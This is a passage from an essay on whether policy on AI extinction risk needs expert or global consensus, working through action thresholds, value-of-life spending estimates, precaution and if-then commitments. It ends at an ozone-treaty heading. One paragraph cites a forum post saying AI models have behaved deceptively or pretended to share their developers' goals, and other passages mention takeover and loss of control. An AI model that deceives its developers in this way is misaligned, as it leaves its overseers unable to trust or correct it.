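# Does policy on AI risk need expert or global consensus?

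## What "consensus" means and why policy is said to need it

Policy on AI risk consists of the laws, official standards and international agreements that governments use to try to limit harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The possible harms range from cyberattacks and AI-assisted terrorism to a loss of human control over systems far more capable than people, which some researchers think could end in human extinction. Specialists disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are, and governments disagree about what to do. A common view is that strong measures should wait until the experts, or the major states, agree. Others hold that policy can reduce risk without full agreement, and that full agreement would not guarantee policy that does.

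The dispute sharpened in autumn 2026. In September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the company, put the risk above 10 percent over ten years, according to Gulf News' *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity*. Bloomberg's editors, in The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, called such scenarios "far from an expert consensus" and recommended prudence over panic. In a reissued essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) ask how seriously governments should take extinction risk when researchers disagree about it. They answer that policymakers should not rely on the published probabilities because no validated method supports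 them.

Others wanted action at once. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argued that governments should ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) without waiting for another warning shot. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in urging governments to act before AI research becomes automated. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and by November Representative Yassamin Ansari was insisting that action "can't wait until 2027", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

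The sceptics still wanted governments to act. Bloomberg's editors asked Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities, clarify liability and fund government testing. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor, told AFP that percentage predictions of doom are "absolutely unscientific" and in the same interview urged governments to regulate. A columnist in GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* doubted the extinction story but wanted an independent international body for AI, modelled on a central bank. So people cite the lack of consensus against some measures while recommending others that also lack it. Whether that is inconsistent depends on what exactly the experts have failed to agree on.

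### Four things to agree on

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, distinguish agreement on values, beliefs and preferences. For a risk, it helps to split beliefs in two, which gives four things people can agree or disagree on: whether a hazard exists (belief), how likely and how bad the harm is (belief), what matters most (values), and which measure to take (preferences).

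People can agree that a hazard exists and still disagree about its size. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard decomposition of risk, R = H × E × V, which multiplies the probability of the hazard by the value of what is exposed to it and by the vulnerability of what is exposed. Two people can agree that none of these terms is zero, but if one person's estimate of each is ten times the other's, their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a thousand. Benthall also objects that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard, so even agreement that the hazard exists may be partly verbal. A person can also accept that the hazard exists without having a usable number for it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recounts that Hinton has called a 10 percent chance of doom "not unreasonable" while adding that nobody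 really knows how to estimate it.

People can also disagree about which dangers matter most. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction, fears that superintelligence built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, because AI will filter what everyone reads. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) presents both views. The two disagree partly about likelihood, since LeCun considers fears of an AI takeover overblown, but they would still disagree to some extent if they agreed on every probability. For example, a licensing rule that left advanced AI to a few approved companies might reduce the danger Scher fears and increase the one that worries LeCun.

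In forest policy, agreement on one of these things has done little to produce agreement on the others. Governments agree that the world is losing forest at an unsustainable rate, and most accept that human activity is the main cause. This agreement led them to negotiate, but repeated negotiations have failed to produce a binding treaty, as Grundmann reports in *The role of expertise in governance processes*, drawing on the work of the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov. The extent of the harm deforestation causes across borders remained uncertain. States also ranked the values differently. A Brazilian negotiator, for example, held that forests are national resources, not a global commons.

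### Whose agreement, and what the claim says

Expert consensus is agreement among nearly all qualified specialists on a specific claim. Bloomberg's editors denied that there is a consensus that extinction is likely, but they did not show a consensus that it is unlikely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a survey in which researchers at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of concern put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1, 10 and 25 percent, respectively. If those figures are roughly right, specialists agree neither that the catastrophe is likely nor that governments can ignore it, although three quarters of the respondents put the chance at 1 percent or more.

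Global consensus is agreement among all, or nearly all, states on a measure. Expert consensus is agreement among different people, usually about something else, and neither kind guarantees the other. The columnist at GZERO Media names two obstacles to an international system for AI: President Trump regards regulation as a gift to China, and Chinese officials worry less about doomsday than about foreign espionage and the Communist Party's hold on the country. Better evidence about extinction might shift those positions, but they do not rest on that evidence alone. Calls from some leaders are not global consensus either. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the appeals for pacing and coordination that world leaders made at the United Nations in September, but said that practical solutions were still missing. National legislation needs less agreement than either kind of consensus. Gold and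 Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described divided legislators, but Congress can pass a bill by majority.

If consensus is *necessary*, governments will not adopt, or cannot make work, any measure that reduces the risk until the relevant group agrees. One clear case of an effective measure that governments adopted while qualified specialists still disputed the claim behind it would refute this. The usual candidate is the ozone treaty, which states concluded while the science was in dispute. If consensus is *sufficient*, an effective measure follows once the group agrees. One case of agreement without an effective measure would refute this. Forest policy is a candidate, at least for agreement among governments that the hazard exists.

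Someone who holds that policy needs consensus can answer an alleged counterexample by arguing either that the experts had in fact agreed on the point that mattered or that the measure was too weak to reduce the risk. Judging each historical case therefore requires knowing who agreed, on what, and by what date, and how much the measure achieved. Even if consensus is neither necessary nor sufficient for good policy in general, it could still make good policy much more likely, and it could be indispensable for one class of measure, such as a worldwide ban that a single defector could undo.

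"Necessary" has a moral sense too: governments *ought* not to act without consensus, even where they can. No case history refutes that.

### The linear model

Much of the demand for consensus rests on what scholars of science policy call the linear model, the view that science first settles the facts and policy then follows from them. As Grundmann describes it, basic research produces a true description of the world, applied research fits it to a problem, and decision-makers act on the result. Reducing scientific uncertainty is supposed to produce political agreement. Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Consensus science’ is under attack* states bluntly that expert consensus "is necessary to make sound decisions based on science and evidence". Opponents in a controversy often share the model. Grundmann observes that in the climate debate, campaigners for emission cuts and their critics both assumed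 that cuts would lack legitimacy while the science remained uncertain, so they argued about the science.

The best case for the model is that legislators and voters have to decide technical questions they cannot assess themselves. Their capacity to follow the technical side may be "limited or non-existent", according to the Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy*. They need some signal of what is known, and agreement among specialists is one they can understand. *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, by Caudill, Collins and Evans, recommends the same approach for courts.

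Consensus is a useful signal because independent agreement is evidence of truth. Suppose ten specialists each have a 70 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, whichever answer is true, and their errors are independent. If all ten say yes, each answer multiplies the odds of yes by 7/3, for a total factor of (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. A reader who started at even odds should now be more than 99.9 percent confident. If all ten say yes but nine copied the tenth, the odds are multiplied by 7/3 only once, and the reader should be 70 percent confident. If all ten say yes but they belong to two independent schools whose members always answer alike, the reader should be about 84 percent confident.

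The value of a consensus depends on how people reached it, which is why Solomon advises laypeople to examine the process in *Scientific consensus needs dissent*. Philosophers of science still debate when one may infer knowledge from agreement, and Miller reviews the debate in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*. A reasonable test is whether truth is the best explanation of the agreement. It probably is when the specialists apply the same standards of evidence, when different lines of evidence point the same way, and when the people who agree differ in background and interests.

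Shared funding weakens the inference. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it, and other sceptics point out that alarming claims can make a company's product look powerful before a stock-market listing. The same doubt should apply to industry specialists who call the risk small, since their employers gain from light regulation. Shared assumptions also weaken the inference. Sandman (2017), who writes on risk communication, suspects that experts' judgments about what is important shape their views of what is true. Climate research may be an example. For years the official estimate of warming from doubled carbon dioxide stayed at 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and some critics say that scientists who doubted the range kept it to avoid looking uncertain. Suppressed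 dissent is a further problem, and the extreme case is German universities under the Nazis, an example in Vridar's *how to recognize a trustworthy consensus* (2025).

For AI extinction risk, the lack of feedback is a more important weakness. Surgeons and pilots earn trust because their successes and failures are visible and they learn from them, a point that *Policy Making in the Post-Truth World* (2021) makes about expertise in general. Nobody gets such practice at predicting human extinction, so agreement among forecasters would be weaker evidence here than in astronomy. Their disagreement is also limited evidence, because without feedback to correct them, specialists would probably disagree whether the true risk were large or small. Overwhelming evidence of danger would presumably have produced agreement by now, so the lack of consensus is some evidence of lower risk, but it falls well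 short of showing that the risk is low.

Even a well-founded consensus would cover only the hazard and its size. Mills (2021), in *Unmasking Scientific Expertise*, makes this objection to the slogan "follow the science" during the COVID-19 pandemic, arguing that decisions under great uncertainty need both scientific evidence and judgments that the evidence does not supply. These judgments include how much weight to give a worst case and who bears the burden of proof.

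### The burden of proof

The burden of proof determines whether the people who want to restrict an activity or the people who want to continue it must supply the evidence or agreement. Suppose experts split evenly for ten years over whether companies can safely build a certain kind of AI system. The burden of proof then decides the outcome, even though the evidence is the same either way. If the government restricts the work only once experts agree that it is dangerous, companies can build throughout the ten years, but if it permits the work only once experts agree that it is safe, nobody can.

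Both defaults had supporters in 2026. The Trump administration let development proceed and relied on companies to voluntarily let intelligence agencies screen advanced models before release. The Sanders and Casar bill would pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist, but it would not require experts to agree before the pause ends. The 2025 Superintelligence Statement, a public appeal, went further and called for a ban that would not be lifted before there was broad scientific consensus on safety.

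Narayanan and Kapoor give the most serious argument for putting the burden of justification on those who would restrict AI. They say that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that forbids the open release of AI models has to justify the sacrifice to those who would have benefited, and a speculative probability is a weak justification. This is the moral sense of "necessary", and it is a substantial objection to measures that impose heavy burdens unevenly.

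Reasonable people also reject the belief that development is safe enough to continue. If the fears are right, companies acting on that belief are exposing everyone else to danger. A liberal can answer that state coercion needs more justification than private activity does. That answer is weaker when the private activity may harm people who never agreed to it, and most liberals allow the state to prevent harm to others. Uncertainty does not settle the matter. Grundmann notes that in the dispute over ozone-depleting chemicals, industry and its critics drew opposite conclusions from the same uncertain models. Much of the debate on "evidence-based AI policy", about how much evidence a rule needs, is likewise about whether development should continue by default.

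The burden of justification can vary by measure. Under the principle that Narayanan and Kapoor invoke, a ban needs much more justification than a duty to report dangerous capabilities in confidence, which restricts freedom very little. On that reading, Bloomberg's editors were consistent when they opposed drastic measures for lack of expert consensus but asked Congress for disclosure rules without it. They should still have explained how much agreement a stronger measure would need, and why those who want to keep building AI should not have to show any.

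## Theory: how people who disagree about a risk can support the same measure

Two neighbours may both buy smoke alarms even if one thinks a fire is very unlikely and the other thinks it quite likely, because an alarm costs little compared with a burnt house. They would probably disagree about a sprinkler system. Simple decision theory shows when a disagreement about risk leads to a disagreement about what to do.

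### The action threshold

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if the government does nothing new, and L the loss in dollars if it happens. Let r be the fraction of that probability that a measure removes, and C the cost of the measure, including any benefits people give up because of it. Without the measure, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss falls to (1 − r) × p × L, but society also pays C. The measure is worth its cost if

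p × r × L > C.

For a measure that reduces the risk, dividing both sides by r × L gives the action threshold, the lowest probability of harm at which the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

p* = C / (r × L).

An adviser only needs to know whether the true probability is above or below the threshold p*. Advisers whose estimates are twice p* and 400 times p* should therefore give the same advice.

This example uses hypothetical numbers. The catastrophe would cause a loss of $10 trillion. For scale, Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) cites a figure of $13.8 trillion for the output the world lost to COVID-19 by 2024. Three experts put the probability of the catastrophe at 0.1, 3 and 20 percent, and they consider three measures whose effects add up.

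| Measure | Cost (C) | Risk removed (r) | Threshold (p*) | Net benefit at 0.1% | Net benefit at 3% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | $50 million | 1% | 0.05% | $0.05 billion | $2.95 billion | $19.95 billion |
| Audit regime | $1 billion | 1% | 1% | −$0.9 billion | $2 billion | $19 billion |
| Long pause | $500 billion | 30% | about 17% | −$497 billion | −$410 billion | $100 billion |

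All three experts support the reporting rule, although the highest estimate of the risk is 200 times the lowest. Two of them support the audit regime, and only the most worried supports the pause. To decide about audits, the government needs to know whether the risk is above 1 percent, but it doesn't need to settle whether the risk is 3 or 20 percent.

The reporting rule is a low-regret measure, one worth taking under most or all of the disputed estimates. Such measures tend to have small effects. If the expert who estimates the risk at 20 percent is right, the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 20 percent to 19.8 percent. This expert can support the rule and still think a government that adopted nothing else had failed. But the expert might oppose the rule if legislators would treat it as a substitute for a pause they might otherwise have passed.

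Now suppose that the same expert comes to believe that a pause would backfire. Perhaps only one country would stop, less careful developers elsewhere would take the lead, and the probability of catastrophe would rise by a twentieth, from 20 to 21 percent. Then r is −5 percent, and the pause adds $100 billion of expected harm to its $500 billion cost. No value of p can justify the pause, because p × r × L cannot be positive when r is negative. A higher p makes the expected harm larger, so a campaigner who showed this expert more alarming evidence about AI would strengthen the expert's opposition to a pause.

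Doubt about whether a measure helps can reduce support for it nearly as much as a firm belief that it harms. Someone might see a 60 percent chance that the pause would cut the risk by 30 percent and a 40 percent chance that it would raise the risk by 30 percent. The average effect is then a cut of only 6 percent, and the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the pause rises from about 17 percent to about 83 percent. Disagreement about cost can be just as hard to overcome. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure diseases and speed up growth might put the cost of a long pause at $5 trillion. That is more than the $3 trillion the pause would save if catastrophe were certain, so again no probability is high enough to justify it.

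Disagreement about p therefore blocks a measure only when the threshold lies between the estimates, and people can often avoid this by finding a less burdensome or more effective measure. If they disagree about whether a measure helps or harms, agreeing on p will not make them agree on the measure. Much of the argument over a national AI pause is about whether it would help, so a better estimate of extinction risk would do little to settle it.

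The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. At that rate, the death of all 340 million or so Americans would be a loss of about $3,400 trillion, and the threshold for the pause would fall to about 0.05 percent. All three experts would then support it. This argument for a pause is inconclusive, because the same arithmetic would justify almost any measure with a positive r against almost any story about extinction. But an expert's probability of "catastrophe" is of little use for setting policy unless the expert also specifies which catastrophe they mean.

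Narayanan and Kapoor object that no validated method supports the published probabilities, and the same objection applies to r and L. A threshold allows a decision to be made with less precise estimates, which helps when the estimates are poor, but someone still has to judge whether the risk is above 0.05 percent.

### Jones's estimate of justified spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the value of life to estimate how much a country should spend on reducing AI risk. He first calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's US output per person (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year, before adjusting for how well the spending works.

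In the model, a representative person divides income between consumption and risk reduction for ten years, and then extinction either happens or does not. With spending x, the probability of extinction is

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−ax)],

where δ₀ is the probability with no spending, φ is the share of the risk that money can remove, and a reflects how effectively money removes it. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1 percent and φ is one half. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The person is selfish and puts no value on future generations. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk of extinction to 0.67 percent.

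The answer varies a lot with the assumptions. It falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if the person also cares about one future generation. Jones ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges, and the average answer was 8.1 percent of GDP. About two thirds of the runs justified spending at least 1 percent, but a third justified spending nothing.

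Jones's model also has an action threshold. His approximation implies that, under his other baseline assumptions, spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds roughly a third of 1 percent. The illustrative expert who puts the risk at 0.1 percent should therefore want to spend nothing, while those who put it at 3 and 20 percent should want to spend a great deal.

The weakest part of the estimate is the effectiveness of spending. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar of safety work removes, so Jones picks ranges that run from no effect to a nearly complete one and leave out spending that backfires. The model also values avoiding extinction by extrapolating from what societies pay to avoid much smaller risks, which may not be legitimate, and it does not identify which measures to fund. Economists have had little time to test the result. Jones presented it at a conference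 whose papers the National Bureau of Economic Research is publishing in a book without waiting for journals to review them, according to DT Next. The 15.8 percent figure should not be treated as a budget, but the model gives better support to the more modest claim that the case for substantial spending does not require a high probability of extinction or any concern for the distant future.

Two people could agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether to go ahead with it, because one of them cares more about extra income or expects AI to cure cancer. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) summarises an earlier calculation of the one-time risk of extinction that people should accept in exchange for AI that greatly accelerates growth. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, they should accept a 33 percent risk. If it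 loses its value somewhat faster, the acceptable risk drops to 2 percent or less. But if AI would also halve death rates, even people in this more cautious group should accept a risk of about 25 percent.

### Waiting for better evidence

The threshold comes from comparing acting now with never acting, but governments can also wait and learn. Economists have studied the value of keeping options open since the 1970s, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed irreversible development of the natural environment.

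Suppose that a year of research would show for certain whether the illustrative catastrophe is coming, and that no catastrophe can happen during that year. The expert at 20 percent, the most worried of the three, expects a gain of $100 billion from pausing immediately. If the government waits, this expert sees a 20 percent chance that the research will confirm the danger, in which case a pause would be worth $2.5 trillion ($3 trillion of avoided loss minus the $500 billion cost). Otherwise the government does not pause and avoids the cost. Even this expert therefore values waiting at $500 billion, five times as much as pausing immediately.

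All three experts should also be willing to pay for the research, which is worth up to $400 billion to the expert at 20 percent, $75 billion to the expert at 3 percent and $2.5 billion to the expert at 0.1 percent, who opposed even the audit regime. People who disagree about a risk have a common interest in finding out who is right, so testing and reporting are natural low-regret measures. A reporting rule might be worth more for the information it gave the government than for the risk it removed directly.

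These figures make waiting look better than it is, because research is rarely conclusive and delay usually does some harm. If there is less than a 20 percent chance that a pause would still work a year from now, the most worried expert should want to pause today. Governments face an evidence dilemma: they can act early on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence that may come too late.

Irreversibility can be a reason for or against restricting AI. A company that has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) cannot recall the copies, whereas a government can lift a pause. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if the harm it does is irreversible. But the effects of a policy can be hard to reverse too. A licensing system may entrench the companies that hold the licences, and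 a pause may lead researchers to move abroad permanently.

Robust decision making, a method associated with the RAND Corporation, does not require people to agree on probabilities at the start. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures, look for policies that do tolerably well in most of them, and identify the conditions in which each one fails. They often compare policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done. In the example, pausing has an expected regret of $497 billion if the true probability is 0.1 percent, and not pausing has an expected regret of $100 billion if it is 20 percent. A government that wanted to limit its worst regret would therefore not pause.

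That conclusion reverses if the loss is $100 trillion. The regret from pausing is then $470 billion if the probability of the loss is 0.1 percent, and the regret from not pausing is $5.5 trillion if the probability is 20 percent. So analysts using this method don't have to agree on probabilities, but they still have to decide how to value the loss and which futures to include. If they all overlook the same danger, they may pick a policy that is robust to every danger except that one.

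### How much evidence is enough

Experts can agree on all the numbers and still disagree about whether a technology "is dangerous". Philosophers of science explain this with the idea of inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The classic statement, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner 1953), starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

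Let a be the harm from treating a safe system as dangerous, and b the harm from treating a dangerous system as safe. If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, it makes sense to treat it as dangerous when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, or equivalently when p is greater than a / (a + b). If the two errors are equally bad, the standard is 50 percent. If missing a real danger is 99 times worse than a false alarm, the standard is 1 percent. Journalists could therefore report that two scientists disagree when both put the probability at 5 percent, because one applies the 50 percent standard and says the evidence of danger is insufficient, while the other applies the 1 percent standard and says it is ample.

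One response is that scientists should report probabilities and let officials decide what is enough. Rudner anticipated this and replied that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted the hypothesis that the evidence supports that probability. Jeffrey (1956) disputed Rudner's premise that it is a scientist's job to accept or reject hypotheses.

Jeffrey's position suits policy well. The same test results might justify letting outside researchers study a model but fall far short of justifying letting a company publish its weights, so one standard of acceptance could not serve both decisions. His position also matches the division between p, which experts can estimate, and p*, which depends on what the public values. But Rudner was right that the two can never be fully separated. To estimate a probability, somebody has to decide which tests were sound and which anomalies to ignore,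 and no expert can attach a probability to every such choice.

In a 2009 passage quoted in *Inductive Risk*, the philosopher Heather Douglas says that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and set burdens of proof accordingly. Scientists who do this without saying so risk deciding for everyone else how much a false alarm matters. Rudner's remedy was for scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make.

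Requiring near-unanimity among experts before the government restricts AI sets a very high standard of evidence. That standard would be right if false alarms were much worse than missed dangers, and people who demand it should defend that assumption.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle applies similar reasoning to government. In the mild version that states adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions forbid a potentially harmful activity until those who want to carry it out show that it is safe.

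The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005), that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance because precautions carry risks too. A regulator who blocks a drug until its maker proves it safe leaves patients with the disease. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. If the principle forbids anything that might do serious harm, it forbids the activity, a ban on it, and doing nothing. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they focus on one vivid danger and neglect the rest. A pause in AI development could likewise delay medicines or leave a less scrupulous government in the lead.

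The mild version avoids this objection because it rejects only one excuse for inaction and does not demand any particular measure. Sunstein accepts it but regards it as close to a truism. Even if it is one, it is worth repeating because it contradicts the view that governments should do nothing costly about AI until the experts agree.

Other defenders have tried to keep a stronger version of the principle. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) would restrict the strong principle to cases that meet three conditions he takes from John Rawls: decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and they care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees. AI extinction risk plausibly meets the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet, because many people care a great deal about the benefits AI might bring, and some have good reason to, such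 as people with an illness that AI research might cure.

Daniel Steel (2015), also a philosopher, argues that a precaution fails if the standard of evidence used to justify it would also rule it out when applied to its side effects. If a speculative path to extinction is enough to justify a pause, then an equally speculative path by which the pause makes extinction more likely is enough to count against it. Sunstein came to support a special principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators also count the costs and risks of preventing them. The two sides now agree that regulators have to consider the harm a precaution might do, but they still disagree about how much weight to give the worst case.

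### Agreeing on the measure and not on the reasons

The argument so far has mostly assumed that people who disagree are putting different numbers into the same formula. But many people would reject the formula, or want entirely different things from AI policy. Political theorists have long asked how such people can make decisions together.

Lindblom's *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959) imagines an administrator responsible for policy on inflation. The administrator could rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, then compare every possible policy and choose the one that achieves the most. Or the administrator could aim at level prices, allow for a few other goals and ignore everything else. Lindblom thought that real administrators work in this second, more limited way. They have no agreed ranking of values to test a policy against. The University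 of Utah's course notes, *Muddling Through*, summarise the usual test as whether analysts agree on the policy, even if they do not agree on what it is for.

Muddling through, in which governments make policy in small steps, leaves out important possible outcomes, alternative policies and affected values. If analysts all neglect the same outcome, their agreement does not show that the policy is good. The approach is usually tolerable because governments can correct the last step, but it is much less so when an early mistake could be irreversible.

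Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), described an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religious and moral outlooks endorse the same principles of justice for their own reasons. He wanted people to agree on abstract principles even when they disagreed about particular questions. Sunstein, in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), points out that people can often agree on particular cases without sharing abstract principles, and he calls the result an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they feel obligations to nature, because ecosystems need the species, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

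Sunstein's best example is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for criminal punishment. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserves, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others urged them to choose sentences that deter crime, but nobody had data on how detailed differences in sentences affect deterrence. The commission gave up on a general theory and based its guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

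Agreements of this kind have advantages beyond getting a decision made. The losing side loses only that decision, because nobody has officially rejected its deepest convictions, and it may win next time. The agreement also leaves room for new facts. Sunstein concedes that none of this guarantees a good result, and that the Sentencing Commission may have built ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines by copying past practice. He developed the idea mainly for judges, and he accepts that large principles have a proper place in democratic politics.

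Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, brought the idea to AI policy. They were concerned about a split between researchers who work on present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those who work on the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. They recommend an incompletely theorised agreement when a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. They apply it to scientific uncertainty as well as to disputes about values. For example, people worried about criminals misusing language models and people worried about the eventual open release of very advanced systems could support the same norms that make researchers consider misuse before they publish. Stix and Maas also suggest cooperation on military AI, disinformation and technologies that let authorities manipulate citizens.

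This proposal allows for more disagreement than the threshold model, because the two camps do not have to agree on any probability or any definition of the catastrophe. But it assumes that AI policy is urgent, as Stix and Maas acknowledge, and someone who thinks the risks are remote may prefer to keep arguing.

The standard objection is that such agreements are shallow and fail under pressure. Stix and Maas accept much of it. They warn that the parties may not know the limits of their agreement until it fails, and that a premature deal on one policy might cut off a conversation that would have led both camps to a better one. Their worst case is an agreement on words alone, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything, unlike a certification scheme with named safety tests. Sunstein describes something similar in US regulation, where legislators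 agreed that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and left others to work out what that meant.

In the reporting rule example, the expert who puts the risk at 0.1 percent supports the rule because it imposes little burden, and the expert who puts it at 20 percent supports it as a first step. If a company then reports a model with an alarming new capability, the more worried expert wants a pause, while the other still thinks a catastrophe is unlikely and does not. Their agreement on the rule does not extend to the decision about a pause, where more is at stake.

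Shallow agreements still have value despite this serious weakness. The reporting rule still exists after the experts fall out, and the government knows about the dangerous model because of it. The experts are worse off only if the shallow agreement replaced a deeper one they could have reached. For most disputes about AI risk, there is little sign that experts could have reached one soon.

### If-then commitments

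Parties can make an agreement more durable by settling in advance what will happen when an alarming report arrives. They can do this with an if-then commitment, a duty that takes effect when a certain capability is observed. In the Carnegie Endowment's general form, if an AI model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer must delay deployment or development until they are. Companies can adopt such commitments voluntarily, or regulators can impose them.

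The worked example concerns an AI that could act as an expert adviser to someone building a chemical or biological weapon. The trigger is the ability to give a malicious person with, say, a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise, a substantial chance of building such a weapon (for instance, above 10 percent). The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting the advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer who cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

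Testing for the trigger directly would mean giving novices an AI adviser and seeing whether they could build and release a weapon, which nobody should do, so evaluators use substitutes. They can have novices attempt comparable laboratory tasks with a harmless material, or check whether the model answers biology questions as well as an expert. These tests are mostly easier than building a weapon, so a model that fails them is probably some way from the trigger. Developers can leave a margin by adding protections when a model gets close.

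The Carnegie Endowment's claim is that people can support such a commitment without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent. Those who expect the capability soon expect strong protections soon, and those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little more than tests. The threshold model shows why this works, and also where it stops working. Split p into two parts, so that p = q × h, where q is the probability that the capability appears and h is the probability of catastrophe if it does. A commitment to pause once the capability appears has an expected benefit of q × h × r × L. Its expected cost is q × C, plus the cost of testing. If tests are cheap, q cancels out, and the condition for supporting the commitment is roughly

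h > C / (r × L).

Suppose the three experts considering the $500 billion pause all think that the capability would bring a 20 percent chance of catastrophe (h), but put the chance that it will appear (q) at 0.5, 15 and 100 percent. Their overall estimates are still 0.1, 3 and 20 percent, so only one of them supports an immediate pause. But h is above the 17 percent threshold for all three, so they should all support a pause that begins when the capability appears. Even the most sceptical expects this to bring a net gain of $500 million, before subtracting the cost of testing.

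The result changes if the sceptic thinks the capability is quite likely to appear (q = 50 percent) but would be almost harmless (h = 0.2 percent). The sceptic's overall estimate is still 0.1 percent, but the commitment is no longer worthwhile. If-then commitments can reconcile people who disagree about what AI will be able to do, but they are much less effective when people disagree about how dangerous a given capability would be or whether a pause would help.

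These commitments also depend on good tests and on people keeping their word. The Carnegie Endowment concedes that evaluators will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability, and that people who think the risk is huge and imminent may find the whole approach too lax. The approach works better for sudden catastrophes than for harms that build up from many small incidents. Voluntary commitments are unlikely to restrain companies that see a large commercial opportunity, so in the long run the approach needs regulation and probably international coordination. Until then, a company can include an escape clause that frees it if a rival without such commitments is about to overtake it. The clause makes the commitments easier to sign, but it also releases the company from them in the kind of race that many people fear.

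The parties may also be tempted to move a trigger once it is reached. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, imagines conditions for halting development that someone might have written in 2020, such as a model that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' goals. It argues that models have since met or nearly met all of them, and that companies should now pause as if they had promised to. The post is weak evidence about real commitments, because it chose its triggers in hindsight and nobody had agreed to them. But it suggests that people easily get used to capabilities that would once have alarmed them. A trigger is more likely to hold if the parties write down the test and the response beforehand, and let someone other than the developer decide whether a model has met it.

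## The ozone treaty: a control agreement reached while the science was disputed

Decision theory can show that people who disagree about a risk have good reason to support the same measure, but we have to look at history to learn whether governments ever act on such reasons. Both sides of the argument about consensus cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. Some say it succeeded because scientists had reached a consensus, and others say it succeeded without one.

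### A hypothesis and a ban on spray cans

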